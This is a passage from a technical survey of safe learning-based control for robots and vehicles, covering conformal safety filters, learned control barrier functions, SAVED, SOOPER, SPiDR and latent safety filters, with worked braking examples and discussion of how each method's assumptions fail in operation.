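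SafeCARL records the absolute error between the predicted and actual values of the barrier condition. The filter permits an action only if the predicted value exceeds the conformal bound $S$ on that error. According to the paper's theorem, the true condition then holds at that step with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The statement covers a single step, and the chance of at least one missed bound grows with the length of the episode. A missed bound doesn't have to cause an accident, because the true condition may still hold, and even if it fails, the system doesn't immediately leave the safe set. But the theorem gives no failure probability for an episode, and it doesn't show that a permitted action always exists within the machine's limits.

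Exchangeability is the weaker point. A learning agent keeps changing its policy and visiting new states, and the filter, like a planner, can favour actions whose safety the model overestimates. Past errors may therefore be a poor guide to the next one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that online data can easily violate exchangeability, and they use an adaptive version that updates the error level after each step:

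$$\alpha_{k+1}=\alpha_k+\eta(\alpha-e_k),$$

where $e_k$ is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_k$, which widens the next interval. Adding up the updates over $K$ steps gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K e_k=\alpha+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{K+1}}{\eta K}.$$

If the filter treats the interval as infinitely wide whenever $\alpha_k$ falls to zero or below, $\alpha_k$ can't drop below $-\eta$. With $\alpha_1=\alpha=2\%$, $\eta=0.005$ and 1,000 steps, at most 2.5% of the bounds fail, whatever the data. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so several misses can still come in a row as the car nears the wall. While the interval is infinitely wide, the filter can't certify any action. The paper's proof of the per-step claim uses the ordinary conformal formula, so it still depends on exchangeability.

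Zhou and colleagues ran 100 simulated experiments on a cart-pole and 100 on a quadrotor. The cart-pole's rough model had a cart mass 50% too high and a pole mass 50% too low. The quadrotor's model had a mass 20% too low and left out the wind. An experiment counted as safe only if the system stayed in the safe set through all training episodes.

| Method | Cart-pole, safe experiments | Quadrotor, safe experiments |
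|---|---|---|
| Earlier learning method without a filter | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier filter that ignores model error | 19% | 0% |
| SafeCARL | 100% | 98% |

Without the error allowance, the same filter almost always failed (middle row), so the allowance contributes a great deal. SafeCARL failed much less often than a 2% miss rate per step would allow, probably because many misses are harmless. Still, two failures in 100 independent experiments are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence, and Zhou and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

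## Using demonstrations and a model together

Suppose a driver brakes fully at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the wall, and stops with 6.7 metres to spare. The recording shows that a car at that distance and speed can avoid the wall, but it includes no car travelling at 20 m/s with only 35 metres left. An engineer whose dynamics model has the correct braking deceleration, 6 m/s², can calculate that this car would also stop, with 1.7 metres to spare. The model covers every distance and speed, but the engineer can't tell from the model alone whether 6 m/s² is correct. The engineer can check that value against the recording, at least for full braking from 20 m/s.

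Demonstrations show where safe behaviour is possible, and a model predicts what happens in states the demonstrations don't cover. Methods that combine the two differ mainly in how accurate the model must be, how densely the demonstrations must cover the states, and whether the guarantee is about reward or safety.

### Learning a model from a teacher's flights

The E3 algorithm of Kearns and Singh learns a model by steering towards states and actions it has not yet modelled well. On a helicopter, some of these lead to a crash. Abbeel and Ng's first crash with their autonomous helicopter happened during exploration, even though a human was flying it. The pilot was moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges to explore the limits of the flight envelope, and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air.

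Their algorithm replaces deliberate exploration with a demonstration:

1. A teacher performs the task several times. The program records the states and actions and averages the total reward.
2. The program fits a dynamics model to all the data collected so far.
3. It computes a near-optimal policy for that model.
4. It runs the policy on the real system for a fixed number of trials. If the average reward is at most $\Delta/2$ below the teacher's, it returns the policy. Otherwise it adds the new data to the old and goes back to step 2.

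Every policy the algorithm tries is its best current attempt at the task. Abbeel and Ng prove that, given enough demonstrations and enough trials per policy, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final policy's expected reward is at most $\Delta$ below the teacher's and the number of policies tried is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

The proof for finitely many states and actions goes as follows:

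- The demonstrations make the model accurate for the states and actions the teacher often uses. The model therefore predicts the teacher's reward correctly, and later data cannot spoil this.
- The planner could have chosen the teacher's policy. So the policy it does choose scores about as well as the teacher's in the model, or better.
- If that policy does clearly worse on the real system, the model overestimated it. By the simulation lemma, the policy must then have a probability of at least $\Delta/(16HR)$ per trial of reaching a badly modelled state-action pair, where $H$ is the horizon and $R$ the largest reward per step.
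- Each such visit adds data about that pair. The number of pairs is finite, and each needs only a limited number of visits before the model is accurate there, so the failures have to end.

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the limit on the number of policies is

$$\frac{32HR}{\Delta}\left(\ln\frac{4}{\delta}+\frac{64H^4R^2|S|^3|A|}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{64H^2R|S|^3|A|}{\Delta\delta}\right).$$

For a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a maximum reward of 1 per step, the limit is about 8 trillion policies when $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$. This is a worst case, and the algorithm would surely need far fewer in practice. But an engineer can't use the theorem to get a useful estimate of how many failures to expect.

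Abbeel and Ng prove a similar result for continuous systems whose next state is linear in the control and in known features of the current state. Their proof holds even if an adversary picks the later data to mislead the model. The number of badly predicted steps can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of policies tried. If the algorithm kept failing, that number would have to grow in direct proportion to the number of policies tried. It would eventually exceed the bound, so the algorithm must stop before then.

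#### What a failed policy can do

The theorem limits how many policies fail, but not how much harm each failure does. In the earlier example of a model fitted to gentle braking, the first policy brakes too late from 20 m/s and hits the wall at 10 m/s. The new data reveal the true braking limit, and the next policy is better. Under the theorem, this counts as a success after one failed policy. The formal algorithm would repeat the crash, because it runs each policy for the full number of trials before evaluating it.

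The final policy may also crash, because it is tested on its average reward and a crash can lose at most one episode's reward. If the teacher always earns 90, a policy that crashes and earns nothing in 5% of episodes but earns 95 in the rest averages 90.25 and passes the test.

Abbeel and Ng argue from experience that policies of this kind tend to be more benign than exploration policies. They had flown dozens, and none jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot had. This is a good reason to prefer the algorithm to E3, but the observation comes from one helicopter and is not part of the proof.

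The proof doesn't require a good teacher, only a model that is accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones are therefore enough, and even bad demonstrations alone will do if they pass through the right states. The demonstrations matter here for the states they visit, since the learner never copies the teacher's actions.

### A barrier function from safe recordings

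A safety filter requires a safe set, but for most machines nobody has a formula for one. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn a safe set from an expert's safe trajectories. They assume that the engineer doesn't know this set but knows the dynamics exactly, in the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, and can list the geometrically unacceptable states, such as those in which two aircraft are too close.

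The method draws a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every recorded state. Together the balls form a region $D$, which must not contain any unacceptable state. Around $D$ the method adds a thin layer and fills it with artificial sample points. It then looks for the simplest function $h$ that satisfies three constraints:

$$h(x_i)\ge\gamma_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{at recorded states well inside } D,$$

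$$h(x_j)\le-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}\quad\text{at the sample points in the layer},$$

$$\nabla h(x_i)\cdot\big(f(x_i)+g(x_i)u_i\big)+\alpha(h(x_i))\ge\gamma_{\text{dyn}}\quad\text{at every recorded state } x_i \text{ with the expert's action } u_i.$$

The three $\gamma$ values are positive margins. The first two constraints place the boundary of the safe set inside $D$. The third is the barrier condition from the section on safety filters, with a margin added.

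The third constraint uses both the demonstrations and the model. The expert supplies an action $u_i$, and the model gives the rate at which $h$ changes under that action. Because the expert's action is one the machine can carry out, this addresses a problem with the hand-designed filters, which could require harder braking than the brakes could deliver.

A computer generates all the points in the layer around $D$, so nobody has to record a crash to get examples of unsafe states. Many of these states may be safe, but the method treats them as unsafe because the expert never visited them.

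#### How dense the recordings have to be

The constraints hold only at the sampled points, and the guarantee has to hold everywhere in between. Consider a state $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ or less from a recorded state $x_i$. If the left side of the third constraint changes by at most $L_q$ per unit of distance when the action stays at $u_i$, then at $x$ it is at least $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}-L_q\epsilon$. This is non-negative if

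$$\epsilon\le\frac{\gamma_{\text{dyn}}}{L_q}.$$

The expert's action at $x_i$ is then also permitted at $x$. The same argument gives $\epsilon\le\gamma_{\text{safe}}/L_h$ for the safe states and a spacing below $\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/L_h$ for the artificial points, where $L_h$ bounds how steeply $h$ changes. If all three conditions hold, Robey and colleagues prove that $h$ is a valid control barrier function on $D$, so a filter that uses $h$ keeps the system inside the learned safe set.

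An engineer can't satisfy these conditions just by choosing large margins, because $h$ has to fall from $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ at the safe states to $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ at the artificial points. With a slope of at most $L_h$, this takes a distance of at least $(\gamma_{\text{safe}}+\gamma_{\text{unsafe}})/L_h$. The method therefore drops the first constraint for recorded states closer to the layer than that. Larger margins allow sparser data but shrink the guaranteed safe set.

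The expert can help by showing how to get away from danger. Near the edge of the safe region, an action that moves the system firmly inwards satisfies the barrier condition by a wide margin, while one that moves it along the edge barely satisfies it. Recordings of a driver who comes close to a wall and then brakes are more useful than recordings of one who always stays far from it.

#### Experiments in two and six dimensions

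Robey and colleagues first tested the method on a system with two state variables, both of which had to stay below 1. The expert controller moved the state in circles around the origin or towards those circles. The spacing between recorded states was 0.017 and the margin $\gamma_{\text{dyn}}$ was 0.01, so the barrier condition could change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance. They checked the theorem's conditions at the data points, and all held.

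The learned safe set was a ring with an inner radius of about 0.23 and an outer radius of 0.40. The disc inside the ring is harmless, but the method labels its edge unsafe because the expert didn't go there. The paper proposes leaving out the artificial unsafe points when the system can't get from such an area to an unacceptable state without first crossing the certified set, because the area is then safe too. In simulations, the filter also brought the system back to the ring from starting points well outside $D$, where the proof doesn't apply.

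In the other task, two simulated aircraft flew towards each other and had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The state has six variables: two position coordinates and a heading for each aircraft. One data set came from 400 runs of an automatic controller that already used a hand-derived barrier function. Another came from people who steered both aircraft in a browser game. The researchers trained a neural network on each set, and both networks maintained the required separation for every starting position tested. The learned barrier functions were more conservative than the hand-derived one, which let the aircraft pass closer together.

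The result with human players is more informative, since the automatic expert's recordings already reflected a working barrier function. But for the aircraft, Robey and colleagues report checking only the controller's behaviour, not the theorem's conditions. Training a network also turns the three constraints into penalties, so the finished network may still violate the constraints at some points. Checking it afterwards requires a limit on how quickly its gradient changes, and the only general method Robey and colleagues know of is to estimate that limit from samples.

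### The cost of coverage

The number of points needed to meet the density condition grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Covering a region of width $r$ in $d$ dimensions at a spacing of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $(r/\epsilon)^d$ points. If the spacing is 1/60 of the region's width, which is close to the value in the two-dimensional test, that is on the order of $60^d$ points.

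| State variables | Points needed | Recording time at 60 states per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 216,000 | 1 hour |
| 4 | about 13 million | 2.5 days |
| 6 | about 47 billion | almost 25 years |

The last column assumes that no two recorded states are the same, so real recordings would take longer. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

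Robey and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is undesirable, but reply that experts occupy only a small part of the state space, so the region to cover is much smaller in practice. The arithmetic partly supports them. If the expert's region is a tenth as wide in each of the six dimensions, about 47,000 points are enough at the same absolute spacing, which take 13 minutes to record.

Shrinking the region also shrinks the certified safe set, so the filter blocks behavior the expert never demonstrated, even when that behavior is safe. The region also can't be arbitrarily thin, because $h$ needs room to fall from its positive margin to its negative one. And an expert who avoids danger leaves few recordings near the true boundary, where the filter has to intervene most.

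Knowledge of the dynamics can also reduce the number of points needed. Whether two aircraft collide depends only on their relative position and relative heading, which three numbers can describe. Using this symmetry reduces the number of points for the aircraft task from 47 billion to about 216,000. The same reduction is not possible for a robot arm whose six joints all matter.

### Allowing for errors in the model and the camera

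Lindemann and colleagues drop the assumption that the dynamics are known exactly. They keep the three constraints but replace the barrier condition in the third with the robust version described earlier, which allows for errors in the model and in the estimated state. If the data are dense enough and the stated error bounds are correct, the learned function keeps every system that satisfies those bounds inside the safe set.

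Perception error also tightens the density condition. When the program estimates the state from camera images with an error of up to $\Delta_X$, the expert's states are known only approximately, so the effective spacing grows from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon+\Delta_X$, multiplied by a factor for how quickly the images change with the state. With a spacing of 0.02 and an error of 0.1, the data are effectively six times as sparse. Recording more demonstrations can't reduce the effective spacing below 0.1, so beyond a certain point the engineer has to improve the camera system.

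Sampling the layer around the demonstrated region is difficult in practice, so the method also finds the region's edge automatically. A recorded state near the edge is among the nearest neighbours of few other states. The program relabels states with this property as unsafe, even though the expert visited them safely. In the driving experiment it relabelled 40% of the data, a considerable loss of safe territory.

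That experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. The task was to steer a car to keep it in its lane while a built-in controller handled the speed. The model had four state variables, including the car's distance from the lane's reference path and its heading error. The expert was another automatic controller that knew the exact state. The researchers recorded the expert on a left turn of one course, trained the barrier function on those recordings, and tested the function on that course and another.

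Given the exact state, the learned controller collided once on the new course. In another version, a neural network used dashboard images to estimate the distance from the path, while the program still received exact values for the other variables. Unsurprisingly, this controller fell further behind the expert, since the expert didn't have to rely on images.

The collision is consistent with the theorem, because either the car started outside the certified set or one of the premises was false on that course. The premises were not guaranteed to hold, since the model error bounds of 0.1 were estimates and the perception bound, also 0.1, was a chosen allowance. With that perception bound and the experiment's margin of 0.01, the density condition would require the barrier condition to change by no more than 0.1 per unit of state, even with infinitely many recordings. Lindemann and colleagues'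 algorithm checks whether the conditions are "satisfactorily satisfied", and they concede that satisfying all of them may be impossible in practice.

### SAVED and the way back to familiar states

The predictive safety filters described earlier require every plan to end in a terminal safe set. *Extending Deep Model Predictive Control with Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) builds a similar set from recorded demonstrations. Its method, SAVED, is for repetitive tasks with a nearly fixed starting state and a known goal. The demonstrations have to be successful, but they can be slow and clumsy. The learner is penalized only for the time it spends outside the goal.

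The method collects all the states from which the robot has gone on to complete the task, beginning with those in the demonstrations. Any state within a distance $r$ of a collected one counts as familiar. At each step the planner then does the following:

1. It samples many possible sequences of the next few actions.
2. It simulates each sequence several times in a learned dynamics model, a set of five neural networks.
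3. It discards a sequence if too many of its simulated runs violate a constraint, such as touching an obstacle, or if any run ends in an unfamiliar state.
4. Among the remaining sequences, it picks the one with the lowest predicted time to the goal. A learned value function estimates the part of that time after the end of the plan.
5. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again.

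After each successful episode, the new states join the collection, so the familiar region grows. The robot becomes faster than the demonstrations by taking shortcuts between familiar states.

With this arrangement, the plan only has to reach a familiar state, which may be a few steps away, rather than the distant goal, so the model's prediction errors have less time to grow. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared SAVED with a planner that used the same constraint check but had no familiar region or value function. This planner had to plan all the way to the goal, and on one of the robot tasks it violated the constraints almost every time.

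The distance $r$ must be chosen carefully, however, because a state close to a demonstrated one can still be unsafe. Suppose the driver once stopped safely from 20 m/s at 34 metres, where the car needs 33.3 metres to stop. A state with a speed of 21 m/s at 33 metres is only 1.4 units away, but from there the car needs 36.8 metres. If $r$ is 1.5, the planner counts this state as familiar even though the car can't stop in time. The constraint check can also miss small risks. If the planner simulates each sequence 20 times, a sequence with a 1% risk of violation will show no violations in 82% of cases.

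#### What the SAVED proofs assume

Thananjeyan and colleagues prove that the robot always satisfies the constraints, that it continues to reach the goal from one iteration to the next, and that its expected cost never increases. The proofs assume known dynamics with bounded disturbances, exact solutions to the planning problem, and no violations allowed in the simulated runs. They also assume that, from any state in the collection, some policy can keep the robot within the collection whatever the disturbance, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

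The tested method meets none of these conditions exactly. It learns the dynamics, samples a limited number of plans, and accepts states that are merely close to a collected one. The proofs give reasons for the design, but evidence that it is safe has to come from the experiments.

#### Tying knots with a surgical robot

SAVED never violated a constraint in four simulated navigation tasks, each with 50 to 100 demonstrations. Without the requirement to end in a familiar state, it succeeded much less often, especially among obstacles.

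The researchers then trained it directly on a da Vinci surgical robot, whose cable-driven arms are imprecise and expensive to damage. The robot had to perform the demonstrated movements faster while staying within 1 cm of the original paths.

| Task | Steps in the demonstrations | Steps after training | Success rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a figure of eight | 40 | 26 | Over 80% |
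| Surgical knot, one arm learned | 34 | 22 | Over 75% |

Success means reaching the goal and staying there without violating any constraint. After 50 iterations of training, which took about an hour, the robot tied the knot in all 20 trials. The other algorithms mostly failed at both tasks.

These are impressive results for an hour of practice, but the robot wasn't always safe while it learned. Up to a quarter of the training runs on the knot failed, and the paper reports "only occasional constraint violations" in both tasks. In the laboratory, a violation meant leaving a 1 cm tube around a path, but the same error in a patient could cut tissue.

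### SOOPER and the fallback policy

SAVED keeps the learner close to states from which an earlier attempt succeeded. SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, instead relies on a *fallback policy* that the engineer provides, which can come from a simulator or recorded data. This policy is conservative and safe but may perform the task poorly. The learner acts as long as the fallback policy could still take over afterwards without exceeding the cost budget.

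The switching rule makes this precise. At step $t$, the learner proposes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. SOOPER allows it if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)\;+\;\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;<\;d,$$

and otherwise carries out the fallback policy's action. The sum is the discounted cost so far in this episode, and $d$ is the budget. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the system takes action $a_t$ now and follows the fallback policy from then on.

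Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and $\gamma^t$ is 0.5. If $Q$ is 8, the total is $4 + 0.5 \times 8 = 8$, so the learner may act. If $Q$ is 14, the total is $4 + 0.5 \times 14 = 11$, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy acts. By tracking the cost so far, SOOPER uses information about the past that a policy based only on the current state lacks.

In the car example, the fallback policy can be full braking. If the lowest plausible braking deceleration is 5 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs up to 40 metres to stop. It covers 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so the learner may hold its speed for another 0.1 seconds when it is 42 metres from the wall, but not when it is 41 metres away. Once data have raised the lower limit to 5.8 m/s², the car needs at most 34.5 metres to stop, and the learner may still hold its speed for another 0.1 seconds at 36.5 metres.

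The safety proof assumes that the fallback policy meets the budget from the start. The rule then lets the learner act only if the fallback policy could take over at the next step and still keep the expected total within the budget. So the learner can always hand over control without the expected total exceeding the budget.

#### What has to be true

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. It has several premises:

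- The fallback policy meets the budget under every dynamics model that is plausible at the start. From every state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.
- The dynamics model stays calibrated throughout learning.
- The engineer knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and the same kind of norm bound that ActSafe needs.
- The noise is Gaussian and independent at each step.

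A policy cloned from the expert could serve as the fallback, but the engineer would have to show that the clone itself meets the budget under every plausible model. The expert's own good record wouldn't be enough to show this.

Finding the worst plausible model for each action is intractable, so SOOPER calculates $Q$ with the model's average prediction and adds a penalty at each step. The penalty is the model's uncertainty multiplied by

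$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a limit on the kernel, $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the width of the uncertainty interval and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $n=4$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, this multiplier is 5,940. A model uncertainty of only 0.001, a hundredth of the noise, would then add about 6 to the cost of every step, six times the highest real cost. With the theorem's own constant, the fallback policy would remain in control until the model was extremely accurate.

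#### Learning to do better than the fallback

The learner trains in the model, where mistakes are harmless. Whenever the switching rule would hand control to the fallback policy, the simulated episode ends, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn. It therefore avoids a switch only when it can earn more by acting itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states reduce the uncertainty, so the rule can permit more actions.

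Wendl and colleagues prove that the average gap between SOOPER's reward and the best safe policy's reward shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. ActSafe's guarantee on reward covers only the final policy, so earlier policies can earn arbitrarily low reward.

#### Benchmarks and a race car

Like the neural version of ActSafe, the tested version of SOOPER uses an ensemble as its dynamics model. The researchers found the ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable, but the estimates have not been proven to satisfy the calibration assumption.

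In five simulated tasks, SOOPER used a fallback policy from a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. It stayed within the cost budget throughout learning in every task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other algorithm that also stayed within the budget. The comparison included SAILR, which also relies on a backup policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems. All the algorithms started from the same initial policy.

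SOOPER also stayed within the budget on a cart-pole task with camera images as input, and on a navigation task where the fallback policy was learned from 2 million recorded steps without a simulator. On the navigation task, it earned more reward than the other algorithms.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car running at 60 control steps per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and in the motion-capture system that measured its position. The fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator. Wendl and colleagues ran the training five times with different random seeds. By the end, SOOPER earned roughly twice the fallback policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

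This is better evidence than most methods in the field have, because the learning happened on a real machine that behaved differently from the simulator. The evidence is about average cost, though, and neither it nor the guarantee rules out hitting a tyre in a particular run. The guarantee also concerns expected discounted cost, while the experiments measure undiscounted cost.

Wendl and colleagues name two open problems: guarantees that the system avoids particular states with high probability, and learning from one continuous run without resets, both of which a car on a public road would need.

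### The methods compared

The strongest guarantees in the table rest on the premises that are hardest to check.

| Method | Recorded behaviour supplies | Model supplies | Proven guarantee | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Accurate data where the teacher goes, and a score to match | Each new policy to try | Reward close to the teacher's after a limited number of failed policies | That any trial is free of crashes |
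| Robey and colleagues | Safe states, with a workable action for each | The exact effect of each action on the barrier function | Forward invariance of the learned safe set, if the data are dense enough | Safety if the model is wrong or the data are sparse |
| Lindemann and colleagues | The same, from sensor readings | The effect of each action, with error bounds | Forward invariance for all dynamics and state estimates within the bounds | That the bounds are correct |
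| SAVED | A familiar region that every plan must reach | Short predictions from the current state | Constraint satisfaction with known dynamics and exact planning | Safety with learned dynamics |
| SOOPER | A fallback policy, unless a simulator provides it | A pessimistic cost for handing over control | Expected discounted cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | A limit on failures in any single episode |

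## How the assumptions fail in operation, and which failures can be detected

Engineers check the assumptions behind a guarantee before a machine starts work, but those assumptions can become false later, as brakes wear out, loads change or roads freeze. A *monitor* is a program that looks for signs of such failures while the machine runs, usually by comparing the model's predictions with sensor readings. Its warning is useful only if it arrives while the machine can still avoid harm.

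For the car, we can calculate how early that has to be. Suppose the safety filter correctly assumes a braking deceleration of $b$, and the true value then drops to $b'$. The filter still starts full braking at a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, but the car now needs $v^2/(2b')$. The warning must therefore come at least

$$\ell = \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b'}-\frac{1}{b}\right)$$

metres before the point where the filter would brake. At 20 m/s, with $b = 6$ m/s², this gives:

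| Change | Braking now | Warning needed | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes | 5.8 m/s² | 1.1 m early | Any hard stop in the preceding days |
| Load 25% above the car's normal mass | 4.8 m/s² | 8.3 m early | Slower acceleration when the car pulls away |
| Ice in front of the wall | 2 m/s² | 66.7 m early | The moment the wheels reach the ice |

When a change becomes detectable matters more than how large it is. Suppose a single measurement of full braking has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². A loss of 0.2 m/s² is too small to detect from one measurement, but it can be detected from the average of 100, which three hard stops provide at ten measurements per second. If the brakes lose 0.01 m/s² a day and the filter allows for full braking to drop to 5.5 m/s², the engineer has weeks to replace them. Ice reduces braking so much that one measurement is enough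 to detect it, but by then the car can't stop in time.

Even slow wear can stay hidden if the car never brakes hard enough to show it.

### Where each premise breaks

A change in load or surface makes the dynamics model wrong. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai simulated a three-link robot arm carrying a load up to 30% lighter than the one used to compute its safe set. From difficult starting positions near an obstacle, the arm avoided a collision in only 27.5% of trials. A wrong load affects every movement, so a monitor can often detect it before the arm gets near anything. A change of surface gives less warning. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as its model predicts. The error appears on the first step inside the zone, and the time left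 to react depends on how far away the obstacle is.

A safety filter can't respond to a hazard that its input doesn't contain. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses pairs of scenes in which a ball has the same position and velocity but a block sits in a different place, so the same push is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter that reads only the ball's position and velocity must give the same answer in both. This violates the assumption that the observed state determines what happens next. Nothing looks unusual until the ball reaches the block, and by then it may be too late to act.

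Late readings break the bound on the error in the estimated state. In one of Cao and Bansal's hardware tests, a robot arm running at 15 steps per second received observations ten steps late. In that two-thirds of a second, a car at 20 m/s would travel 13.3 metres. A prediction test can miss such a delay while the car moves at constant speed, because each late reading matches the prediction made from the previous one. The error appears only after the car brakes and the reported speed does not fall. Time stamps on the readings would reveal the delay much earlier, provided the clocks agree.

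When objects touch, tip or slip, a tiny difference in the action can completely change the outcome, which breaks the assumption that similar states and actions have similar results. In another of Cao and Bansal's simulations, an arm must put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. A filter that didn't adapt to model error intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Useful warnings have to be based on what happens before contact, such as the arm moving too close.

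Demonstrations show how other drivers react to the expert, but they may react differently to the learner. Few drivers cut in when the expert follows closely, but more may do so if the learner leaves a larger gap. Suppose a driver moving at 15 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead of our car, which is moving at 20 m/s. If both then brake at 6 m/s², our car needs a gap of 14.6 metres to avoid a collision, so it is already outside the safe set when the problem can first be detected. The filter of Cheng and colleagues coped with an inaccurate model of neighbouring drivers in simulated traffic, but those drivers couldn't learn. Real drivers may cut in more often once they notice that the car always yields.

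A model can make large errors in situations its recordings don't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated vehicle that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted the result of driving into that area, it showed the vehicle jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A program can check whether a planned step resembles the recordings before the machine takes it, so this failure can be detected earlier than the others.

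### The sim-to-real gap

A policy trained in a simulator can be relying on a wrong model from the moment it starts operating. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between the simulator's dynamics and those of the real machine. The usual response is *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy in many simulators with different masses, motor strengths or friction. The policy has to perform well and meet its cost budget on average across these simulators.

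*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that meeting a cost budget in simulation doesn't guarantee safety on the real machine. Each of two actions may lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step. Otherwise there is no reward or cost. Suppose action A leads to that state with probability 60% in every simulator but 70% in reality, and action B with probability 50% in every simulator but 60% in reality. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 5.4, action A just meets the budget in simulation and earns more than B, so the policy chooses it, but its real expected cost is 6.3. Adding more simulators of the same kind wouldn't help, because they all underestimate the probabilities.

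Their analysis bounds how much a policy's real cost can exceed its simulated cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D.$$

Here $C_{\text{sim}}$ is the expected discounted cost averaged over the simulators, and $L_C$ limits how quickly the expected future cost changes with the state. $\bar D$ is the average *Wasserstein distance* between the simulated and real next states, which is the smallest average distance the simulated outcomes must move to match the real ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_C = 1$ and an average distance of only 0.01, the real cost can be 0.99 higher than $C_{\text{sim}}$.

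Nobody knows $\bar D$ before running the real machine, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement among the simulators. At each training step it predicts the next state with $n$ simulators and trains the policy on the modified cost

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the predictions, summed over the state variables, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the simulated cars differ only in how strong their brakes are. Their predicted speeds vary in proportion to the braking command, so the variance at full braking is about 11 times the variance at 30%. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to brake early and gently.

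The theorem guarantees that the real expected cost stays within the budget if the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the true gap. To connect disagreement to the gap, As and colleagues assume that reality is close to the average of the simulators. The resulting bound includes a term for model mismatch that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. If every simulator omits black ice, their predictions can agree perfectly about a road where the real car will skid.

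#### SPiDR on two robots

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They tested each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1. On the Go1, a step incurred a cost if any joint moved into the outer quarter of its range, because excessive motion can make the legs collide.

SPiDR stayed within the cost budget on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on hardware. On the car, it also earned less reward than SPiDR because it often overshot the target. SPiDR's policies completed all their Go1 trials without falling. RAMU, a robust method trained in a single simulator, followed the commands in only 12% of its trials and fell in the rest.

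These results are strong evidence that the penalty helps, but ten trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The safety is also not fully "zero-shot", meaning achieved without any prior experience on the real machine, because the recommended procedure tunes $\lambda$ through trials on the real robot, starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first run is safe only if the initial guess was large enough.

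Two simpler alternatives did worse. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of throttle strengths from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomisation safe. On the real car, lowering the cost budget during training, even to zero, didn't make it safe either. With a budget of zero, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the budget even in simulation.

SPiDR selects a policy before deployment and does not change it afterward. Its range of simulators can include some future wear, but if the machine's behavior drifts outside that range, another component has to detect the change.

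### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

The filters of Seo and colleagues work with camera images. A neural network, the *encoder*, compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent*, and a world model predicts how the latent will change. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had already used such a model to calculate a safety value for each latent, with the same kind of reachability analysis as the filters described earlier. Their filter, LatentSafe, replaces the proposed action if the predicted safety value is too low. If the world model wrongly predicts a safe outcome, the filter usually lets the action through.

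Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds a warning about unfamiliar steps. Several networks predict the next latent, and the filter measures their disagreement $u$ in a way that separates lack of knowledge from ordinary noise. It then calculates

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell,\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

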